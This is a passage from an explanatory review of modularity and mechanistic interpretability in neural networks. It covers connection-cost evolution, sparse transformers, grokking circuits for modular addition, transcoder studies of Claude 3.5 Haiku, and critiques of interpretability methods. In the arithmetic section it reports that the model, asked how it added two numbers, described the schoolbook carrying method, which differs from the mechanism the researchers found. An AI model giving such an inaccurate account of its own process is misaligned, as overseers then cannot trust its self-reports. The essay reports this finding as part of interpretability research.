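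*Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* describes a test of this explanation's prediction about living things. As predicted, bacteria whose environments change more tend to have more modular metabolic networks. This is only a correlation, but it is better evidence than the individual examples that Wentworth repeats from Alon's book, such as the ribosome. The ribosome's job hardly ever changes, and most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own.

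Switching goals do not reliably produce modules, though. According to *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, the effect appears only at certain rates of change and is absent in some types of network. It is also unclear how many natural environments change in this way, with the same subproblems recurring in new combinations.

*Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* proposes a cause of modularity that doesn't require switching goals. A single genome has to produce different patterns of gene activity in different parts of the body, and evolution has to add new patterns without spoiling the old ones. Modules keep the patterns from interfering with each other. This explanation fits embryos better than switching goals does, since many body structures face fairly constant demands. But specialisation can't be sufficient to produce modules, because the fly's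 gap genes also produce different behaviour in different places using shared wiring.

### A price on connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, kept the goal fixed and penalised long connections instead. Real nerves take material and energy, and long ones delay signals. The researchers evolved small neural networks to detect whether a target pattern was present in both halves of an eight-pixel input, with four pixels on the left and four on the right. In one set of 50 runs, selection was based only on accuracy. In the other, selection also favoured networks with shorter connections, but this preference applied only a quarter of the time.

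After 25,000 generations Q was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. Clune and colleagues also checked whether the modules matched the task. In 56% of the runs with the cost, the best division of the network put the left and right pixels in different groups. In 39%, the network contained one unit that perfectly answered the question for the left half and another that did so for the right. Neither result occurred in any run without the cost.

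The median network evolved with a penalty on connections was perfect, while the median network evolved without it was right 98% of the time, perhaps because a network with fewer connections has fewer numbers to tune. The modular networks also adapted faster. When the question changed from "both halves" to "either half", networks evolved with the penalty needed about 3 generations to become perfect again, and the others needed 65. When the question changed from "either half" to "both halves", they needed 12 and about 220 generations respectively.

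Clune and colleagues then searched for the most accurate network at every combination of connection penalty and modularity. They found perfectly accurate networks throughout the range, which explains why selection for accuracy alone doesn't lead to modules. Penalising the number of connections worked as well as penalising their length, and combining the penalty with switching goals raised modularity further.

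One of their control experiments makes the result harder to interpret. The networks had to report whether any four of the eight pixels were on, a task that doesn't divide into left and right. The connection cost raised Q here too, although by less. Networks with a low connection cost tend to form clusters whatever their task, so an analyst who finds clusters can't assume that the task has matching parts.

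### Short wires in trained networks

Researchers can easily add a second objective to evolution, or to gradient descent by adding a term to the loss. But the units of an ordinary neural network have no positions, since swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the output. No connection is therefore longer than any other.

Liu, Gan and Tegmark, in *Seeing is Believing*, gave each unit a place on a plane and trained networks to minimise

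L + λ × sum over connections of (length × |w|),

where L is the usual loss, w is the connection's weight and λ sets the price of wiring. Gradient descent can shrink an expensive connection but can't move a badly placed unit, so their program also swaps units within a layer whenever this shortens the wiring. On simple tasks the modules became visible in a drawing of the network. When the network had to learn a formula of the form f(g(x), h(y)), for example, separate groups of units dealt with the separate parts. The tasks were all small, and nobody knows whether the method would work on a large language model.

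Ordinary training may produce some clustering by itself. In 2021 Daniel Filan and colleagues found that trained networks are typically more clusterable than untrained ones, meaning that they divide better into groups of units with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. The causes were still unclear in 2022, when Lucius Bushnaq, Callum McDougall and colleagues, who had started a project on modularity on the forum LessWrong, published a list of ten experiments they wanted others to run.

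Clusters in a trained network may still not have separate functions. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) found that the two halves of their digit network specialised only when there were almost no links between them. Specialisation also required the features of the environment to be separable, and it appeared more readily when the network was short of resources. They found much the same in several architectures. Specialisation also changed over time within a single run of the network, depending on when information passed through it and how much, so a unit may not have a single role.

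*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that forcing a network to be clusterable lowered its accuracy and produced clusters with no meaningful role. Its proposed method makes groups of units compete for inputs. One term in the loss encourages each input to use only a few groups, and another encourages different inputs to use different groups. Accuracy stayed close to normal, and the groups' activity became correlated with the classes of input. This correlation is encouraging, but it doesn't show what the groups do, since a group could be active for every picture of a cat without helping the network recognise cats.

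### Language models with mostly zero weights

Transformers are the neural networks behind today's language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and allowed them only a small fraction of the possible connections. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

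The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a quotation with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a search removed as many components as possible, by freezing them at their average activity, while keeping the loss on the task below a set level. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model with the same overall loss. When the researchers removed only the components in a circuit, performance on its task fell sharply.

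The circuit for quotation marks has just nine connections. One unit becomes active at any opening quotation mark. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, an attention head (a component that copies information from one place in the text to another) uses the first unit to find the mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where it determines the answer.

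Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a high average indicates a list within a list. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

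These circuits are small, but they are connected to the rest of the network. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to it, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283. Gao and colleagues were hopeful that someone could work out the quotation circuit by following its connections without knowing the task, but thought this would be difficult for the bracket circuit. They had also picked circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day to interpret.

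Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability. Among models of the same size, those with more zero weights had smaller circuits but made worse predictions. Increasing the model's size while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both, but the team has had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They don't expect sparse models ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones. Clune and colleagues' tiny networks, however, became more accurate when connections were penalised, so the effect of such a penalty on performance evidently depends on the task and the method.

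*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the comparison on models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and on the third only some of them did. But the search also found a circuit for a nonsense rule, which was to say "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. That circuit was over 95% accurate with about 30 components, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she". So the search can assemble a mechanism from parts that the full model uses differently.

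Drori says this is a flaw in the search and has little bearing on sparse training itself. But it weakens the 16-fold figure, which depends on a similar search. The mistakes on long lists are stronger evidence because they occurred in the complete model. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) gives some further support. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

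### One skull from two networks

Two networks can produce identical outputs even though one has much clearer parts than the other. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) showed this with pictures from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A small neural network drew each image by computing every pixel's colour from its coordinates and distance from the centre. The site showed 15 variants at a time, and the visitor chose one or more as parents of the next generation. Visitors had no set target and often changed their minds about what they were making. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

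Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train a network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to copy the skull. The copy looks the same as the original. Because the only input is a position, they could also draw each unit's activity over all possible inputs as a picture, and so compare the insides of the two networks completely.

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and different units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or close one eye. In the trained copy, the units form a disorderly patchwork, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing any one weight distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained copy's representation fractured, because it stores the same regularity in separate pieces, and entangled, because it mixes things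 that should be independent.

Kumar and colleagues checked whether the trained network had tidy features that didn't line up with its individual units. They looked along other directions in its activity, and also changed many weights at once in random directions. They still found disorder in the trained copy and meaningful variation in the original.

Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley used an evolutionary algorithm like Picbreeder's to try to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had many more units and connections than the originals. This suggests that the fixed target matters more than whether networks are evolved or trained by gradient descent. The skull's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like faces, and they looked like faces before they looked like skulls, so each new feature could build on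 an older one. Visitors also tended to continue with images that had interesting offspring. Like Kashtan and Alon's switching goals, this indirectly favours networks that small changes can usefully alter.

A network trained on one picture is very different from a language model, which learns from an enormous variety of examples and might benefit from reusing what it has learned. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data might unify a fractured representation. They also report a hint of fracture in GPT-3, which could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. It may have had a single procedure for adding, or it may have learned enough separate ones to cover both cases, and we can't tell which from its answers alone.

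Two follow-ups suggest that the difference has practical effects. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) studied how networks lose old knowledge when they learn something new. In one experiment, they built networks by hand to compute y = |x|, with both sides of the V sharing the same slope. They repeatedly retrained these networks on a different slope and back again, using only positive values of x, and then checked the negative side. The hand-built networks forgot much less than networks that had learned the function from scratch. Picbreeder networks had the same advantage over trained copies. But the benefit depends on the new material fitting the old structure, since too large a jump in the slope could break the symmetry.

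Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, found a way to get more regular representations from gradient descent. A second network learns to compress and reconstruct the activity of the first, and the loss rewards the first network for being easy to reconstruct. A network trained this way to draw a Picbreeder butterfly had visibly more symmetric units. The researchers also trained small transformers on division modulo 97, a task where networks typically memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones. With the extra term, the median network learned to solve new problems in about a twelfth as many steps as with weight decay alone. (Weight decay is a common method that shrinks every weight slightly at each step.)

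The speed-up is measurable, but the judgement that the butterfly network is better organised is based on how its units look. Lehman and Stanley also co-wrote all three papers, so a test by an independent group would be valuable.

### What language-model training rewards

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a vast collection of text. This text contains many tasks that share subtasks, as Kashtan and Alon's two goals did. But training normally mixes the tasks together and scores them all by the same rule, so the model doesn't have to recover from a change of goal every few steps. Later stages of training do change the goal, though only a few times. Kumar and colleagues add that a model is trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, before it can use one to learn the other, and so may learn some of its arithmetic twice. This duplication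 is speculative, but such training does lack the gradual order in which the skull evolved.

Ordinary training doesn't penalise extra connections either, even with weight decay. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, which can favour more connections. Suppose two units carry the same signal to a third. One connection of weight 1 has a penalty of 1² = 1, while two connections of weight ½ do the same job with a penalty of (½)² + (½)² = ½. Liu and colleagues' penalty, which uses |w|, would be the same for both arrangements if the connections were equally long, and a fixed penalty per connection would favour the single one.

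Mixture-of-experts language models come closer to the competition between groups of units, because they send each piece of text through only a few of many blocks. But Gao and colleagues point out that almost all the weights in these models are nonzero, so the connections inside each block can be as tangled as in any other network.

Language-model training most clearly meets the condition that one system must do many different things without letting them interfere with each other. A model has to continue a poem, a legal contract or a computer program with the same weights. However, the evidence that this requirement produces modules comes from simulated gene networks, and the fly's gap genes meet a similar requirement with shared wiring. So there is little reason to expect an ordinary language model's wiring to separate into blocks, though it could still contain functional modules that share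 the same weights.

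## Do trained neural networks contain parts that people can understand?

Training rarely separates a network's wiring into blocks, so researchers mostly look for parts in its activity or in patterns among its weights. They have come closest to a complete explanation with a small network that does only one kind of sum.

### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition works like a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 7 hours after 8 o'clock is 3 o'clock, because 15 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do modular addition with 113 numbers instead of 12. They trained the main network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised these but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, it also answered nearly all the other sums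 correctly.

Nanda and colleagues worked out how. The network learns to place the numbers around a circle, with the number a at the angle

w × a, where w = 2πk/113.

The whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers go round the circle between 0 and 113. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two angles as in school trigonometry:

cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

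sin(wa + wb) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30°. The number 8 is at 240°, with cosine −0.5 and sine −0.87, and 7 is at 210°, with cosine −0.87 and sine −0.5. The formulas give a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 for the sum of the two angles, which corresponds to 90°, or 3 o'clock.

The network then gives every possible answer c a score of

cos(w(a + b − c)),

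which is 1 for the right answer and less for all others. With 113 numbers, though, two wrong answers score 0.998 at any single frequency, so a little noise could tip the balance. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2.

This formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the test loss fell. Removing the five frequencies lowered the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. Someone could write this algorithm by hand, so the explanation comes close to the third grade of understanding, which is being able to rebuild the system.

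The circular mechanism also explains the sudden improvement in training. It developed gradually, alongside the memorised answers, but accuracy on new sums jumped only later, as weight decay removed those answers.

### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that very similar networks can do the same task differently. Their task used 59 numbers, and they changed the attention mechanism, which copies information between positions in the text. In a standard transformer, attention can help multiply the two inputs, as the trigonometric formulas require. When they fixed attention at a constant value, the network learned a method that needs no multiplication.

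It takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 7 and 8 lies in the direction of 7.5, which is half of 15. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is near. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm, because the lines cut the circle into slices, and they call Nanda's the Clock. The Pizza's score for an answer c is

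|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which should make the method fail for some pairs of numbers. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both midpoints are at the centre, so the method can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. When the researchers left the network only one of its circles, it failed on numbers a certain distance apart, as predicted, and its overall accuracy was 33%. With three circles, which fail at different distances, accuracy was 91%.

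Some networks used several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm at once, and others used methods with no circle. If such similar networks can differ this much on a toy task, explaining one may reveal little about another.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, later argued that Clocks and Pizzas are two versions of one scheme, in which each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and several frequencies together leave only one. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 4 is 5. A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors this way, so the network's groups are approximate, and each contains numbers that lie close together on one of its circles. The theory predicts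 that the number of frequencies needs to grow only as the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained fit this prediction well.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then examined a Clock network that Zhong's group had published. Within each frequency, the activity of its first layer of units formed the same flat disc as in a Pizza network. They conclude that the pure Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in ordinary training. The outputs of Nanda's network still fit the cosine formula, so the dispute is about the intermediate steps. But it means that researchers may have misdescribed part of the mechanism of even the best-explained network in the field.

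A network can also look disorganised because researchers are analysing it in the wrong terms. Networks that learn modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a less understandable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this apparent disorder disappears when each number is written as a power of a fixed base. Modulo 7, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, one adds their exponents, 2 and 3, and looks up the fifth power, which is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. The network also multiplies by adding exponents, and it uses circles to add them.

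### More features than units

In a language model, single units are usually much harder to interpret. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction across many units.

Three features can share two units, for example, if their directions are 120° apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each unit's activity by the matching number in the feature's direction and adds the results. If only the first feature is active, its reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5. A function that turns negative numbers into zero then removes these errors. But all three features use the first unit, so a researcher who looked only at that unit would find it hard to interpret. If the first two features are active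 together, their readings are only 0.5 each, so superposition works best for features that rarely occur together.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to recover the separate features. It converts a layer's activity into a much longer list of numbers and reconstructs the activity from that list. Its loss penalises both reconstruction errors and nonzero entries, so after training only a few entries are active for any one piece of text. Many of the entries represent something recognisable, such as a particular phrase or a sentiment.

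A transcoder has a similar list but learns to predict a layer's output from its input. It can therefore replace the layer, which lets researchers trace how one feature affects another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025) built a version in which each feature can contribute to every later layer, and used it to replace all the ordinary units in an 18-layer language model, leaving the attention mechanism unchanged. The new model's top choice of next token (a word or piece of a word) matched the original's in 50% of test cases. The figure is probably higher for ordinary text, because the test excluded easy cases, in which the original model was at least 80% confident.

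Researchers have also applied these tools to networks trained on biological data. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) reports that researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features in protein models that match known binding sites and structural motifs. But in models trained on the gene activity of single cells, researchers found that the attention mechanism reflected which genes rise and fall together, not which ones regulate others. So people can understand parts of a network even if the network has not learned how a cell works.

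### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a transcoder with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. In one experiment, they asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered "Austin". It might have first worked out that the state is Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

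Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both an indirect and a direct route from Dallas to Austin in the language model. On the indirect route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that promote naming a capital, and these combine with the Texas features to produce "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues note that the two routes form a coherent feed-forward loop, the motif that Alon's group found in *E. coli*. In the bacterium, that loop can filter out brief signals, but nothing in this experiment suggests that it does so in the language model.

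The researchers grouped and labelled the features before testing them. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they instead suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found using a similar question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model uses a separate step for the state, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce California's capital.

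They also studied how the model adds 36 and 59. One route estimates that the answer is around 92. Another uses features that act like a lookup table. If one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, the answer ends in 5. Combining the two gives 95. Yet when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, including carrying the 1.

The same lookup feature also becomes active in very different texts. In one academic citation, it helped the model predict the year in which volume 36 of a journal appeared. The answer was 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal began. Replacing the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction to 1998. The feature is a functional module because it does the same job in different settings.

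Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, it reveals only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. For example, it does not explain why attention moves information from one place to another. When the model names the opposite of "small", an important step seems to work by changing where attention takes information from, which the method cannot detect.

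### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

The parts of a network can be understandable without forming a neat procedure. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models, the largest with 70 billion weights, answer short sums such as 226 − 68. They mainly describe Llama3-8B, Meta's model with 8 billion weights. They first searched for the components it uses for arithmetic. When they froze everything else at its average activity, the model kept 96% of its performance on sums it normally gets right.

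Within those components, about 200 units per layer in 16 layers are enough for each operation. Most follow simple rules. For example, one unit becomes active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and makes those answers more likely. Others respond to whether a number is even or falls in a certain range. Each rule raises the score of the right answer, 158, only slightly, but together they usually raise it enough for the model to choose it. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

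Researchers sorted 91% of the 3,200 most important units for each operation into types of rule. To test these types, they switched off all the units of one type at a time. Accuracy on the sums that the rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and by less on other sums. However, the researchers devised the categories themselves, and they counted a unit as following a rule even if the overlap was only a little over 60%.

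Nearly all the important units have a role people can understand, but nobody can state the whole method briefly. The rules are also of little help in predicting which sums the model will get wrong. The sums it got wrong had more matching rules than those it got right, but those rules gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. To predict a particular mistake, a researcher would have to add up many small contributions, which is close to running the model.

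### Counting months in tens

Later work on a very similar model found more order. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. Earlier research had shown that language models represent the months in a circle. Based on how the small networks do modular addition, one might expect this model to move six steps around that circle.

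To find the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying part of the model's activity from the question about August into an ordinary sum. The model often answered 14, or sometimes 114, but never a month. When they copied activity in the other direction, from 6 + 8 into a question about months, it tended to answer "February".

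Much of the addition takes place in 28 units in one layer, about 0.2% of the layer's units. They form groups that track the sum's remainder when divided by 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For 18 + 4, one group indicates that the answer is even, another indicates that it leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, and together the groups indicate 22. Switching off these units reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other units in the layer reduced it only to 86%.

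This partly reconciles the two accounts of arithmetic. A unit that responds to even answers looks like a rule of thumb by itself, but it can also be part of a regular system for representing numbers. The evidence for that system is much narrower, though. Nikankin and colleagues studied four operations in 16 layers, while Feucht and colleagues explained addition in one layer and did not work out how the model converts 14 to February.

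*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes this as a truly general and reliable algorithm, and argues that finding it is a reason to trust the model on new sums, as long as the model keeps using it. The algorithm's generality is well supported, since the same units work for numbers, months, weekdays and hours, but its reliability is not. The model gets only 82% of the month questions right even when the offset is a year or less. For many of the longer offsets it gets wrong, it computes the correct sum but fails to convert it to the right month.

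### Do the same parts appear in different networks?

If separately trained networks developed the same parts, researchers could reuse explanations, much as biologists hoped to do with network motifs. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* lists shared representations among phenomena that appear across many kinds of network. Arithmetic provides good evidence of shared representations. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies in which networks trained on modular addition arranged the numbers in a circle. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric method in a network that generates images. Feucht and colleagues cite several groups that found language models representing numbers with periods such as 2, 5 and 10.

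Networks can share a representation without sharing a computation, however. Llama-3.1-8B represents the months in a circle but does not use that circle to add, and the Clock and the Pizza start from the same circle but then compute differently. Researchers have also disagreed about how networks combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) studied networks that learn to combine such operations and proposed that one general algorithm covers both permutations and modular addition. McCracken and colleagues report that another team later analyzed networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and found a different method. McCracken's group thinks this method also fits its own, more abstract scheme.

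Whether the parts recur therefore depends on how much detail we require. A researcher who knows the general scheme may still be unable to predict what removing a particular unit will do.

### Taking the weights apart

The diagram for the Dallas question explains one answer to one prompt. To explain a model's behaviour in general, researchers would need to know how its features interact on any prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to read these interactions from the weights between their transcoder's features. They found that the interactions were often harder to interpret than the diagrams for single prompts, because many of the connections interfere with one another.

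Another approach is to divide the network's own weights into pieces. Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that sparse autoencoders and transcoders treat each layer as a black box, because they learn only from its inputs and outputs. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) requires that the pieces add up to the original weights, that as few as possible be necessary for any one input, and that each be as simple as possible.

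Suppose a layer has two inputs, x and y, and two outputs, 3x + y and x + 3y. All four weights affect the outputs whenever x and y are both nonzero. But we can split the layer into two pieces. The first adds 2(x + y) to both outputs. The second adds x − y to the first output and subtracts it from the second. The second piece contributes nothing when x = y, and the first contributes nothing when x = −y. The pieces have separate functions even though they share all four connections, so this method can find functional modules that a wiring diagram would not show.

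Progress has been quick. Apollo Research describes a first version that worked on toy networks but required a lot of tuning and sometimes mixed separate mechanisms together. In May 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applied an improved method to a small language model, including its attention layers, which transcoders and sparse autoencoders have struggled with. During training, the method removes pieces of the network that it predicts are unnecessary for an input, choosing the combinations likely to change the output most. If the output does change, the method has to divide the network differently. Its developers consider the approach more or less ready for models that people care about.

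Other groups have tried larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) divided weights in Qwen-3-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights, into pieces according to the features each piece reads or writes. They used the pieces to edit the model and to recover mechanisms behind a well-known network circuit. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that still works when it replaces every attention and ordinary-unit weight matrix in a model. The replacement requires some further training, so the readable version is not exactly the original model.

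These methods might eventually explain a whole model, but after dividing all the weights into pieces, researchers would still have to work out what each piece does and how the pieces work together.

### How much have researchers explained?

The shares that researchers report measure different things, so they are not directly comparable.

| System and task | Share explained | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
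| Small transformer, addition modulo 113 (Nanda and colleagues) | 95% of the variance in output scores | Dispute over the intermediate steps |
| Llama3-8B, short sums (Nikankin and colleagues) | Components that keep 96% of performance | Covers only sums the model gets right |
| Llama-3.1-8B, addition in one layer (Feucht and colleagues) | 28 units that keep 86% accuracy, against 95% normally | Other layers, and the conversion to months |
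| 18-layer model, general text (Ameisen and colleagues) | Same next token in 50% of harder cases | Attention |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, varied prompts (Lindsey and colleagues) | Satisfying insight for about a quarter | Most mechanisms, even in the successful cases |

The high percentages come from narrow tasks. The 96% for Llama3-8B also measures how well researchers located the components, not how well they understood them. The toy network is the only system for which a short formula accounts for nearly all the behavior.

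The two largest models of known size in this evidence each have 70 billion weights. One is Chinchilla, where researchers spent months studying a single task, and the other is the largest of the four models in which Nikankin and colleagues found rules of thumb for arithmetic. The broadest account of one model is probably still the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size Anthropic has not published. It covers facts, sums, medical diagnosis, questions about opposites in different languages, and rhyme. Before starting the second line of a couplet, the model often activates features for the word that will end it. When the researchers inserted features for a different word, the model ended the line with that word in 70% of 25 poems.

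*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of this work, states that the company's developers do not understand how models do most of the things they do. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka conclude that most research in the field addresses only parts of the goal of reverse-engineering a whole network.

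## How can a wrong explanation be told from a right one?

Researchers who fail to explain a system can check whether their methods are at fault by trying them on something people already understand. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), the biologist Yuri Lazebnik did this as a thought experiment. He imagined how his colleagues would repair an old transistor radio if all they knew was that it should play music.

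Biologists studying how a radio works would buy many identical working ones, sort the hundred or so components by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One researcher would find that removing a certain wire stops the music, and would name the long metal rod it leads to the Most Important Component. A rival would show that some radios play without the rod but need a piece of graphite, the Really Important Component. They would argue until a third researcher found a switch that determines which of the two a radio needs. An engineer would probably recognise the rod and the graphite as two aerials.

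All these findings would be true and would help if the fault were a burnt-out part. But if the radio were silent because several adjustable parts were out of tune, neither the list of parts nor the wiring would reveal it. Lazebnik thought a repairer would succeed because engineers share a precise, quantitative language and can spot familiar modules, such as amplifiers, in an unfamiliar diagram. Engineers can only spot modules if the system has them, and nobody could see any in the wiring of Thompson's chip.

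### The Donkey Kong transistors

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran a real version of this experiment by applying the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to simulate every one. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip running the start of three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They already knew a good explanation of the processor, the one engineering students learn, in which it fetches an instruction, decodes it, and carries it out using its arithmetic unit and small internal stores.

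They first jammed each transistor in the "on" state, one at a time, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Jamming any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. Each of those 186 belongs to a simple device, such as an adder, that only one game happened to need at that stage. A researcher who knew nothing about processors might wrongly conclude that some of them are specialised for *Donkey Kong*.

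Neuroscientists also plot how a neuron's activity varies with what an animal sees. Jonas and Kording similarly plotted each transistor's activity against the brightness of the latest pixel. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness, but the five shown in the paper have no direct role in setting the pixel's brightness. Their responses probably reflected different stages of the game.

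Other methods found some real structure. One tests whether past activity in one region helps predict later activity in another. It correctly showed that the processor's registers affect its accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Another method summarised all the activity as six patterns, some of which matched the processor's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. None of these results explained how the processor computes, even though the simulation produced a perfect wiring diagram and about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

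Jonas and Kording accept that better experiments would have revealed more. A game uses many parts of the processor at once. If they had made the processor repeat a single operation, such as addition, jamming transistors could have shown which ones perform it. A better theory would have helped too, since someone who expects an adder can look for one. Nanda's and Feucht's groups had both advantages when they studied how networks add.

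The methods in this experiment largely missed modules that the processor's designers had put there, so failing to find modules is weak evidence that a system has none. The experiment doesn't show, however, that outsiders can't understand a processor.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

Conversely, an explanation may pass its tests and still be wrong. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR for two inputs, X and Y. Several methods produce the same outputs through different intermediate steps. One checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks separately for "X but not Y" and "Y but not X".

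The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to test every possible circuit in it. Eighty-five circuits still computed XOR perfectly when the rest of the network was deleted. For each of these, they found on average about 536 ways to interpret the units as logic gates that fitted their activity, or more than 45,000 in total. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for parts of the network that could carry out each step. For 159 of these placements, including some for each algorithm, copying activity recorded on one input into a run on another had exactly the predicted effect.

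Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks. The reduction is mildly encouraging for language models, which do many tasks with the same weights.

Some of these explanations pass because the tests are easy. A circuit that computes XOR on its own has enough parts for the task, but the full network may rely on other parts. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so few cases could rule out an explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest that explanations should also have to account for the parts they leave out.

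When several explanations fit, someone who only wants to predict the output can use any of them, but an engineer who wants to change one step has to know which steps the network really takes.

### Features that appear in only one run

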